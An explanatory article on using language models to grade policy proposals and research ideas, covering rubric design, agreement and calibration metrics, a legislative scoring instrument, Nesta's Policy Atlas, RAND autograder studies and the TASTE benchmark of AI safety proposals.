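# Using AI systems to grade policy proposals and other strategic and normative work

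## What is an AI grader asked to judge in a policy proposal?

Policy analysts read proposals such as draft laws and spending plans, assess whether each would work and what it would cost, and recommend one over the others. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of this work. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) reports that many policymakers and analysts already use commercial models to interpret AI legislation and even to score it, and that the results vary with the model and the wording of the request.

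An *AI grader* is a language model used to score, rank or criticise work against stated criteria. The criteria often come as a *rubric*, a written list with scoring levels and, in many cases, a weight for each item. In *single scoring*, the grader gives one proposal a mark, say 7 out of 10. In *pairwise comparison*, it picks the better of two proposals. Pairwise comparison avoids the need to define what a 7 means, but it produces only a ranking, which doesn't show whether even the top proposal is good.

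### Four claims in one reporting rule

A one-sentence policy proposal might require companies that develop advanced AI to report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. New York has enacted such a rule in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. To judge whether the proposal is good, a grader has to assess at least four claims.

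Claims about what a policy's text says are the easiest to judge. For example, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) starts the 72-hour reporting period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, rather than when the incident happens. An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) counts as an incident only if death or bodily injury results. A careful reader can check claims like these against the existing text in minutes, even though lawyers may argue over the meaning of "reasonable belief" until a court rules.

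Feasibility claims concern whether people can carry out the rule, such as whether a developer can work out in three days what its model did, and whether the receiving office will have the staff to read the reports. The Act's provisions allow an informed guess now. It sets up an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, bills large developers for its running costs, and lets a developer amend a report as it learns more, which makes a short deadline easier to meet. The law's first year or two in practice will settle these questions, and California offers a useful comparison because it allows 15 days, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Outsiders will see little of that evidence, though, because the incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office's annual summaries, with anonymised and aggregated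 figures, don't begin until January 2028.

The grader must also judge the causal claim that reporting will reduce harm. This can be tested only after the policy takes effect, and the nearest precedent suggests that the estimate may change even then. From the early 2000s, American states passed laws that oblige firms to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used federal data from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent on average. According to Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, the same three researchers had earlier estimated a reduction of about 2 percent, using data that ended in 2007. Aniket Kesari of New York University, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification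 laws work*, later found that the effect depends on a law's specific provisions. Basic disclosure had a small effect. A duty to notify state regulators lowered reports of identity theft by roughly 10 percent, while laws that failed to exclude low-risk breaches raised them by 4 percent.

The 72-hour rule sends reports to a regulator, so Kesari's 10 percent figure for identity theft is probably the closest analogue, but it is a weak one. Identity theft is common enough to count. The RAISE Act limits "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, and such incidents may always be too rare for anyone to detect a 10 percent change.

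The value claim is that the result is worth having. Suppose everyone agreed that the rule would prevent one serious accident every twenty years, at a known cost to developers. People could still disagree about whether to adopt it, and no later measurement would settle that disagreement the way a count of incidents settles a dispute about their number. A vote can decide the matter without showing that either side is wrong. Van de Laar, in *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?*, leaves such decisions to human policymakers, arguing that an AI system can neither decide what is fair nor be held accountable for the decision.

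A single mark of 7 out of 10 mixes all of this together, so a reader cannot tell whether the three lost points reflect sloppy drafting, an understaffed office, doubtful effects or a dislike of regulation. Carvão and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their tool to scoring, against weighted criteria, how strongly a bill's text addresses aims such as national security or civil rights. The user decides whether the bill would be effective and whether it is desirable.

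### Why policy has no quick answer key

*Ground truth* is an answer, independent of the grader, that shows whether a judgment was right. A grader can often get it for computer code by running the code, but it takes much longer to get for the causal claims in a policy proposal.

A policy's results can take years to measure, as a British probation reform shows. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the probation service in two and handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies, with part of their pay tied to reoffending. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) points out that reoffending data take two years to arrive and that nobody could attribute them to a particular provider. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 percent, and ending the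 contracts early cost a further £467 million. If a grader had endorsed the plan in 2014, outcome data would not have revealed the mistake for years. Yet the feasibility flaw, payment for a result that nobody could adequately measure, was visible from the first day, and Gilbert thinks anyone working in the field could have explained it. Splitting a proposal into separate claims is useful because some can be checked long before others.

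Even when data on a policy's results arrive, they don't show what would have happened without it. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) faced this problem in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, which tests the theory that breach-disclosure laws make firms guard data better because they fear losing customers. They studied Home Depot, an American retailer that lost 56 million card numbers to thieves in 2014. The breach hit every store at once, so there were no unaffected Home Depot stores for comparison. Its rival Lowe's was also unsuitable, because customers who left Home Depot would probably go there. The researchers therefore compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that had none, reasoning that only customers with an alternative could take their business elsewhere. They found no evidence of lost revenue over twenty weeks. The design is ingenious, but it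 covers one firm for a few months and relies on the assumption that shoppers without a nearby Lowe's kept going to Home Depot. Hydari and colleagues call the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled", some two decades after the first of them.

The 72-hour rule will be even harder to study. A handful of companies train the most advanced models and sell them everywhere, so a rule in New York may change their conduct in every state and leave no unaffected group for comparison. Grading also creates a gap in the evidence, because if officials drop a proposal after a grader marks it down, nobody can observe how it would have turned out.

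Proposals about new technologies also face the *Collingridge dilemma*, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it easily but does not know its effects. By the time the effects are plain, companies and habits have grown up around the technology and it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recasts this as a tension between knowledge and control, and argues from forty years of experience that it is real but less severe than Collingridge's starkest version. Regulators did well with novel technologies whose harms arose in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants, and with nuclear power and civil aviation, where engineers could build in layers of precaution. They struggled where the causes of harm were new, where the risk depended on how people responded, and where the technology's capabilities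 were diffuse and ill-defined. AI looks closer to the cases where they struggled, and Carvão and colleagues count the dilemma among the reasons AI proposals are so hard to evaluate. A grade is most useful while a decision is still open, which is also when there is the least evidence to check it against.

### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Without ground truth, evaluators usually check the grader against human judgment. *Expert agreement* is the share of cases in which the grader's verdict matches a qualified person's. For example, if a grader and an expert each pick the better proposal in each of 100 pairs and make the same choice 70 times, expert agreement is 70 percent.

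That number means little without the *chance level*, the agreement that guessing would produce. Flipping a coin would match the expert in about 50 of the 100 pairs, so the grader's 70 is 20 more than chance.

*Chance-corrected agreement* builds the comparison into the score. The usual version is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the 100 pairs, κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Suppose instead that a grader and an expert each reject 80 of 100 proposals and agree on 80 verdicts. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Kappa is slightly lower than in the first case, even though raw agreement rose from 70% to 80%.

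Such gaps occur in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI graders in medicine, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 AI graders on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and reports a larger gap for the best of them, which had raw agreement of 0.85 with the reference verdicts and a kappa of 0.51. By the kappa formula, those two figures require chance agreement of about 0.7. But the paper describes the verdicts as balanced between the two answers and a tie, which would put chance agreement at about 0.33, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

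The choice of experts matters as much as how agreement is calculated. In another study from the healthcare review, one grader scored 0.83 when matching any single expert counted as success, and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. A grader can also agree perfectly with the experts and still be wrong. If the ministry's own officials had graded the probation reform, a model that matched them perfectly would have endorsed it.

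Once a policy's outcome is known, evaluators can score forecasts of it directly. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a grader gives each of ten policies a 70 percent chance of meeting its deadline and seven do, it is well calibrated on that set, but if only four do, it was overconfident.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability a forecast states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If two events are each forecast at 0.8 and only one happens, the average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

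If one bill in ten passes, a forecaster who gives every bill a 10 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, even though they haven't distinguished promising bills from hopeless ones.

### What officials use the tools for now

Most of the documented use of AI in government does not extend to grading. For example, the British innovation foundation Nesta built Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and synthesises evidence about policies around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots that began in late 2025, whose users included ten people from the Cabinet Office and forty from the Department of Health and Social Care. Over several weeks, they tried the tool on live policy questions. They valued it most for getting oriented quickly, finding relevant evidence and comparing what other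 countries had tried.

One research officer at the health department reported that the tool had saved a lot of time on an urgent request of this kind, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. Nesta's findings come from usage data, chat channels and interviews with its own users, with no comparison group, so they cannot show how much time the tool saved. But the officer's remark illustrates well the difference between gathering evidence and judging a proposal. Finding and summarising evidence tells an official what others did and what happened as a result, while judging a proposal means deciding whether it would work here and whether it is desirable.

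There is also demand for help with judging proposals. Former officials told Nesta that they would like tools to scrutinise departments' proposals and pressure-test spending plans. Suggestions from a Nesta workshop included AI personas that criticise a policy idea before public consultation, and profiles of ministers' preferences that could give proposals a first review. Such a profile would be an AI grader whose rubric is the minister's preferences.

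Summarising also requires judgment. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI using four methods. In the most automated use of a language model, a script sent each document to the model separately and got back 57 overlapping themes. The researchers cut these to nine using criteria they wrote themselves, and different criteria would have given an official a different picture of the documents.

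*Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes how the Policy Atlas team also tried grading in a narrow form. The team first had a language model rate documents out of five stars against a rubric, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not see how the tool had arrived at them. The team then had the model only sort each document into a category of evidence, from systematic reviews at the top to expert opinion at the bottom. Fixed rules now turn the category into a score, with a penalty for causal studies that have small samples. The team could check the sorting against 90 examples that people had labelled, because people can look up the type of a study but not the merit of a policy.

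## How does a rubric turn a policy document into scores?

A rubric replaces the broad question of whether a proposal is good with narrower questions, and a formula combines the answers into a number. The scoring tool that Carvão and colleagues built for AI legislation is a useful example because they published enough of their criteria, weights and results for outsiders to check the arithmetic.

### From criteria to an area score

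The instrument covers five areas of AI policy: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each area has six or seven criteria, 31 in all, and the weights within an area add up to 1.

To set the weights, the team measured how much of the content of 91 "model policies" (laws, bills, orders and standards chosen as good examples of their area) dealt with each theme, and interviewed 24 specialists found through personal contacts and referrals. The two sources didn't always agree. Incident response came ninth of ten themes in the safety documents, at roughly 7 percent of their content, but the specialists thought incident reporting important, so the team gave it a weight of 0.15. The specialists found the numbers themselves too abstract to criticise.

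To use a language model as the grader, the team gives it the prompt printed in the supplement, *Policy Attributes and Rubrics*. The prompt casts the model as an expert policy analyst and supplies a definition of each criterion, along with typical statutory phrases and synonyms. The model must return a score from 0 to 100 for each criterion, with a short justification. Five *anchors*, or descriptions of fixed points on the scale, guide the scoring:

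- 0: the bill leaves the subject out
- 25: it makes only a token mention
- 50: it covers the subject openly but in moderate depth
- 75: its provisions are detailed and strong
- 100: the subject is central to the bill, which imposes duties that can be enforced

The area score is then a weighted sum:

area score = Σ (criterion score × weight)

Here is the calculation for an imaginary safety bill with strict reporting rules, strong whistleblower protections and no outside audits:

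| Safety criterion | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | 0.25 | 75 | 18.75 |
| Incident reporting | 0.15 | 100 | 15.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.15 | 25 | 3.75 |
| Human oversight | 0.15 | 50 | 7.50 |
| Whistleblower protections | 0.10 | 100 | 10.00 |
| Third-party audits | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Physical and individual safety | 0.10 | 25 | 2.50 |
| **Area score** | **1.00** | | **57.50** |

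A very different bill, with no incident reporting, could also score 57.5 by earning full marks for testing, cybersecurity and human oversight, plus 25 for whistleblower protections. Readers therefore need the criterion scores as well as the total.

A bill that only required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours would score 15 out of 100 on safety, even with full marks for incident reporting. The score measures how much of an area a text covers and how firmly, not whether the policy would work or is desirable, so a low score doesn't make a bill bad. One specialist worried that a long rubric might encourage over-intervention, since each extra provision can add points.

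### Scoring by resemblance

Carvão and colleagues compared six commercial language models with their own scoring system, which they call the "rubric-calibrated model". The name is a little misleading, because they did not train a language model for the task and "calibrated" does not refer to stated probabilities.

Their system relies on an *embedding model*, which converts a passage into a long list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The team split each document into overlapping 200-word passages, converted every passage and all 31 criterion definitions into such lists, and calculated the *cosine similarity* between them:

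cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. For each criterion, the system keeps the score of the best-matching passage in the document, multiplies it by 100 and applies the weights.

This procedure detects whether a text discusses a subject, but not what the text does about it. The team acknowledges that a clause abolishing incident reporting could score as well as one requiring it. The published scores for incident reporting show these limits. California's SB 53, which allows 15 days to report an incident, gets 62.73, while New York's RAISE Act, which allows 72 hours, gets 55.85. A bill to protect employees who report problems with AI also outscores the RAISE Act, at 60.09. Embedding models are known to have difficulty with numbers within a sentence. *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries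 for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026), a brief from the Stockholm Environment Institute, notes that generic models treat "achieved 40% of the target" and "achieved 90% of the target" as nearly identical.

### Do commercial models flatten policies?

The comparison covered five documents, one from each area. This table shows some of the area scores for three of them: the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates large online platforms; the Colorado AI Act, which targets discrimination by automated systems; and SB 53.

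| Grader | DMA: antitrust | DMA: civil rights | Colorado: civil rights | Colorado: antitrust | SB 53: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own model | 50.31 | 46.00 | 67.45 | 53.83 | 55.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.75 | 29.00 | 65.75 | 0 | 62.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.50 | 33.33 | 70.83 | 0 | 60.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 53.75 | 87.50 | 0 | 78.75 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 60.25 | 63.75 | 0 | 67.50 |
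| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 77.50 | 55.00 | 81.25 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.75 | 45.00 | 71.00 | 0 | 57.50 |

The commercial models, all since superseded, often gave widely different scores using the same rubric. Their safety scores for SB 53 ranged from 50 to 78.75, and their civil rights scores for the DMA ranged from 29 to 60.25. By the rubric's anchors, the lowest DMA score describes a law with little more than a symbolic mention of civil rights, while the highest describes one that covers them explicitly.

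Carvão and colleagues argue instead that commercial models "flatten" a policy by scoring its main subject high and the rest low, whereas their own model picks up the policy's secondary aims. For example, their model gives the DMA between 39 and 50 in all five areas, while Grok gives it 100 for antitrust and 0 for industrial policy.

Another possible explanation for the same numbers is that the team's model never scores a document near zero. Across all 91 documents and five areas, its scores stay between about 29 and 67. It gives the Colorado AI Act 53.83 on antitrust, where all six commercial models give 0. That is higher than its antitrust scores for eight of the ten documents that the team chose as good examples of antitrust policy. One of the eight is the Sherman Act of 1890, the founding statute of American antitrust law, which gets 41.15 on antitrust and almost as much, 40.71, on national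 security.

The wording of the rubric probably explains much of this. The antitrust criteria refer to AI markets, mergers in the AI sector and AI-related enforcement, so almost any passage about regulating AI will resemble them, while a statute from 1890 will not. An executive order on federal purchasing rules has little to do with most of the five areas but scores between 34.75 and 37.16 on every one, which gives a rough idea of the score a largely unrelated document receives.

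A 50 from the team's model therefore doesn't mean the same as a 50 from a commercial model, which is supposed to indicate moderate, explicit coverage. Carvão and colleagues concede that embedding models can compress similarities into a narrow band, and they don't claim that their model is better. But the claim that commercial models miss secondary aims depends on the two scales being comparable.

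There is some evidence for flattening. Gemini and Grok both gave the DMA 100 on antitrust, which requires full marks on every criterion, including those on merger scrutiny and the resources of competition agencies. The DMA mainly sets rules of conduct for large platforms, so these scores suggest that its general subject influenced their marks on individual criteria. The team's DeepSeek example is weaker. They say DeepSeek reduced the AI provisions of the 2026 American defence authorisation act to a single dimension, but it gave the text 33.75 on safety as well as 38.75 on national security.

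The two methods agree more on how the areas rank than on the scores themselves. For both the DMA and the Colorado Act, all seven graders put the same area first and the same area second. The resemblance scores therefore seem informative about which area a law emphasises most, but they can't show that it addresses an area at all.

The team also scored a larger set of 883 American AI policy documents and sorted each by its highest-scoring area. GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the team's own model produced broadly similar totals for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy. They differed mainly over what counted as safety and what counted as national security. Similar totals are weak evidence that the models agree, because two graders can put the same number of documents in a category without choosing the same ones.

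No panel of lawyers scored the five benchmark laws, so nobody can say whose scores are closer to an expert reading. Having a panel score the same laws criterion by criterion would help settle this. An easier check would be to run the team's model on texts unrelated to AI, such as a parking ordinance, and see how far above zero they score.

### Cut texts and faulty sums

Some differences between graders may come from the set-up rather than from judgment. The team's prompt cuts each bill off after 35,000 characters, or about 5,500 words. European laws open with a long preamble, so the commercial models may have scored the DMA without receiving any of its binding articles. An analyst who pasted a long bill into a chatbot could hit a similar limit without noticing.

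The team's own model may not have had complete texts either. Its input was 1,854 passages, or only about 3,000 words per document after cleaning, though the documents include statutes as long as the EU AI Act. SB 53 also appears twice in the results, with a safety score of 55.28 under safety and 43.87 under industrial policy. A fixed calculation should give the same text the same score, so the two entries presumably used different extracts.

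The weighted sum can also go wrong, because the prompt has the language model calculate it. Given whole-number criterion scores and the stated weights, every area score should be a multiple of 0.05, but five of Claude Sonnet 4.5's are not, including its civil rights scores of 33.33 for the DMA and 70.83 for the Colorado Act. All five match a plain average of six criteria (200/6 and 425/6 for those two), which suggests that the model did not apply the weights in those cases. Using an ordinary program to calculate the sum from the criterion scores would remove this source of error.

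The instrument's public website is an illustrative prototype. Its scores come from commercial language models, the kind of grader the paper criticises, rather than from the team's own method.

### Does a more detailed rubric help?

Testing a rubric properly requires documents that experts have already scored. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, used four collections of such documents: 235 school essays, 48 answers about biology techniques, logs of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences, and 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests. None of the collections contained policy documents, and the grading models were from the now-old GPT-4.1 generation.

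The researchers compared five methods by measuring the average gap between the model's score and the experts' score as a share of the scoring scale. The simplest method gave the model the whole rubric in one prompt and asked for a score. In the second, called criteria decomposition, another model broke the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and the researchers tuned the weights of these on artificial examples. The third had a model rewrite the rubric, the fourth used software to optimise the prompt, and the fifth asked a separate yes-or-no question about each item on a list.

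The single prompt usually did best or close to it. Splitting the essay rubric raised GPT-4o's error from 11.9 to 15.5 percent but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's. Splitting the rubric for responses to harmful requests raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8 to 23.5 percent. When a model rewrote the rubric for that collection, errors were around 44 percent or more for every model tested.

Yes-or-no lists had more mixed results. The biology experts had written between 1 and 22 specific items for each question. Checking the items separately cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, from 26.3 to 15.5 percent, but GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0 to 14.4 percent. The test included only 48 answers, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

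Carvão's instrument has 31 separately scored criteria, so a reader can see where a bill lost points. But Dev and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that more criteria will bring scores closer to an expert's. How the criteria were divided probably matters too. The biology items came from experts and described things an answer either contained or lacked, whereas a model generated the essay subcriteria from a general description of good writing.

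Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with small groups of non-experts. On essays, the model's error was 3 percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On biology answers, its advantage over three research assistants was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. The researchers estimate that the model cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. These results are a good reason to use it in place of untrained graders on similar tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether it could replace a legislative analyst.

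The number of scoring levels also affects how closely a model's scores match those of experts. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on short answers to science questions. The model agreed well with experts when it only had to mark answers right or wrong, and less well as the rubric gained levels. Setting aside the answers it graded with low confidence improved accuracy on the rest but left more for people to grade.

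### When the categories are hard to tell apart

Even statements about a document's contents can be hard to grade. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this at RAND in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*. They wrote claims based on RAND's policy research, with some help from AI, and asked language models to judge how faithful each claim was to its source report. The models had to choose among six categories instead of true or false. The categories were designed to distinguish problems such as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies and inferences that went beyond the text.

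The models classified 48 to 54 percent of the claims correctly, well above the 17 percent or so expected from random guessing among six equally common categories. The tests were preliminary and used baseline systems without special adaptation.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a larger test with a similar design. A team led by Matthew DeVerna asked 15 models to predict the ratings that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. The ratings again used six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models did poorly, even with web search and advanced reasoning, but improved when the researchers gave them selected evidence.

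The labels may account for part of the difficulty in both tests. A model can recognise that a claim is flawed and still lose the mark for choosing "partly inaccurate" instead of "unsupported". For a policy analyst, confusing those two is a much smaller mistake than accepting a false claim as true, but both mistakes lower a single accuracy figure by the same amount.

### Sorting first, scoring later

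Nesta ran into a related problem with its evidence tool, Policy Atlas. In an early version, language models rated each policy measure from one to five on strength of evidence and on potential impact. On the evidence scale, one meant anecdotes and five meant a robust randomised trial with a large sample. On the impact scale, one meant speculative claims and five meant strong causal evidence, so the score did not measure the size of the impact. A measure with a tiny benefit could have scored five for impact if a well-designed trial had found that benefit, and a promising measure that nobody had tested would have scored one.

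Policy Atlas describes a category system that replaced the language model's star ratings. The model reads only a document's title and abstract, then assigns a category with an explanation and a confidence score. The tool uses the category only if the confidence is high enough. Fixed rules rate each group of similar policies, starting from the strongest type of evidence available and capping the score if, for instance, that evidence comes from a single study.

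The category system borrows from established hierarchies of medical evidence and from the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which ranks research designs by how well they support causal claims. This gives the model and the user a shared definition to check against. The system is deliberately coarse and gives randomised trials the same base score as quasi-experiments (studies that compare groups not assigned at random), because the team feared a finer scale would be harder to follow.

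A study's category is only a stand-in for its quality. A title and abstract may show that a study was a randomised trial but not that half the participants dropped out. The ranking also reflects a view about what evidence is for. In the team's example of adult social care, officials may learn more about how people experience a service from a small set of interviews than from a large trial. The team has not decided whether different policy fields should have different rankings.

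The Stockholm Environment Institute used a similar method on a much larger scale. Dzebo and Kappe describe a database of 81,758 summaries that a language model extracted from 2,164 policy evaluations and audits covering 116 countries. These documents cover policies already carried out, so the task is easier than judging a proposal. Simpler statistical classifiers sort the summaries into categories for nine variables, such as whether a policy was effective or well implemented, and a fixed table converts the categories to points. A finding of "effective" earns 90, "partially effective" 60 and "not effective" 10.

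The researchers also tried *fine-tuning*, or further training, on 8,852 pairs of labelled texts from the field. This improved the classification of six variables but worsened it for three: outcomes and impact, consistency with other policies, and attribution (whether the policy caused the result). Dzebo and Kappe suggest that these three depend more on context and definitions than on evaluative wording. A phrase such as "missed most of its targets" signals failure almost anywhere, but recognising a strong causal claim requires understanding how the evaluators reached it.

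The brief gives inconsistent accuracy figures for the classifiers. Its text reports an average of 90 percent and a perfect score for agenda-setting, the variable for how an issue got onto the political agenda. Its table of results on held-out documents shows 79.7 percent for agenda-setting and an average of about 85 percent across the nine variables, which range from 78.6 to 90.1 percent. The table's figures are safer to use, although each comes from only 67 to 102 examples.

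A low final score is also ambiguous. Dzebo and Kappe warn that it may mean the policy failed, the evaluators left things out, or both. The classifiers can label an individual summary "No Data", but the difference between missing information and failure can disappear once the formula combines everything into a score out of 100.

### What makes a criterion gradable

Criteria worked best in these studies when a grader could find the answer in the document and a second person could check it. For example, a grader can check whether a biology answer mentions a required step or whether a paper reports a randomised trial. Graders did worse at judging small differences in accuracy, and fine-tuning did not help with causal attribution.

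The anchors in Carvão's rubric fall somewhere in between. The anchor for 0 is easy to check. The anchor for 100, "central focus, enforceable mandates", combines two questions, because a duty can be fully enforceable in a bill that is mostly about something else. Two careful graders could both follow the instructions and score such a duty differently, one giving it 50 and the other 100. This may account for some of the spread among the commercial models.

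The incident-reporting criterion would be easier to grade if it asked separate factual questions. Who must report, and to whom? Which events trigger the duty? How many hours does the developer have, and when does that period begin? What is the penalty for missing the deadline? The grader would quote the clause that supports each answer, or record that the bill has none, and a program would apply the points the users had agreed on.

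This version would record the difference between 72 hours and 15 days, which the resemblance scores missed. People could disagree about how many points a shorter deadline deserves, but they could see the rule they were arguing about. The list leaves out whether 72 hours is a sensible deadline, because no one could determine that from the bill's text.

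## Do AI graders prefer the proposals that experts prefer?

Whether a deadline is sensible is a matter of judgment. The most detailed tests of whether AI graders share experts' judgment are based on research proposals rather than policies. With both, people have to decide whether to commit money and time before they know what will come of it.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. AI safety research looks for ways to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet, so its value can stay uncertain for years. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

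The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the programme. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted each one, and the team edited and added to these questions until it had 45. One question was what research would help when tests show strong defences but new kinds of attack still get through after release. Claude then wrote many proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering reduced them to three per question, or 135 in all. Each was under 300 words and described a four-month project for two people.

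Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 (a typical language model idea) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and rating their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their own scores. The two pairs never spoke to each other, so the team could compare any researcher's judgment with those of two *held-out* researchers who had not influenced it.

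Before discussion, held-out researchers agreed with a researcher's verdict 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 percent across all revised verdicts. Agreement reached 68 percent only for revised verdicts in which the researcher was strongly confident, about a fifth of the comparisons. When the researcher's two scores also differed by at least two points, agreement rose to 83 percent for proposals answering the same question and 79 percent for proposals answering different ones.

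The benchmark contains 92 pairs that pass both filters, with no proposal appearing more than ten times. For many pairs, no held-out researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew one held-out score for each proposal and compared the two. By this method, researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where a held-out researcher had scored both proposals, agreement is 83 percent.

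### No model clearly beat guessing

In the main test, Baig and colleagues gave each of 19 models the researchers' rubric and two proposals, and asked it to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60 percent correct. Kimi K3 got 59 percent, Grok 4.5 got 58, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41.

With only 92 pairs, luck can move these scores a long way. For a grader that guesses, the standard error is

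√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about 10 points either side, so Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. It was also the best of many. If nineteen people flipped coins for 92 pairs, the luckiest would score just under 60 percent on average. The models' scores average 52 percent and have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is very close to what nineteen coin flippers would produce. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

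Newer models did not always score higher. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56 percent, while its Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51 percent.

The gap between models and people seems more reliable than the ranking of models, but it depends heavily on a few proposals. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, making up 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those pairs, agreement among researchers falls to about 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for Fable 5. With only 52 pairs left, the standard error is about 7 points, so chance could explain the difference.

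The labels also come from few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and three researchers, including that one, supplied 79. Others checked these verdicts, but a model that fails on TASTE has mostly failed to predict those three researchers' judgments.

### What helped the models and what misled them

Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, rising from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest. When it scored one proposal at a time, it rose from 46 to 58 percent. This improvement is better evidence of some real ability than the headline score, although both results come from the same 92 pairs. No other model improved in both formats.

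The team also varied what the models received along with the proposals. In this table, "examples" are other proposals with the researchers' scores and comments.

| Percent correct | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |

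The rubric helped all five models, some only slightly. Examples helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but made Opus 5 much worse. The highest score in the table, Kimi K3's 66 percent, came from a set-up that Baig and colleagues decided not to use for the headline results after reading the models' explanations and finding crude rules about each researcher, such as which techniques that person tended to like. Such rules can raise a score without making the model any better at judging research.

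Models did worst when both proposals answered the same question, which is also the most natural comparison for someone choosing between options. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of pairs from different questions but only 31 percent of pairs from the same question. Both the models and the researchers were instructed to ignore how closely a proposal answered its question, since all the proposals did so well enough. But in 42 percent of same-question comparisons, the models' explanations relied mainly on fit with the question. When the team hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on these pairs. The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only 18 such pairs, but nearly every model scored below 50 percent on them when the question was visible.

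The models also gave novelty less weight than the researchers did. The team separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible or newer. The models' own preferences correlated strongly with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83) and hardly at all with their novelty ratings. The researchers' preferences correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the models' novelty ratings and only weakly with the models' importance ratings. The models could apparently detect something the researchers were rewarding but gave it almost no weight. Asking a model which proposal is newer might therefore have predicted the researchers' preferences more accurately than asking which is better, though the team did not test this as a way of grading.

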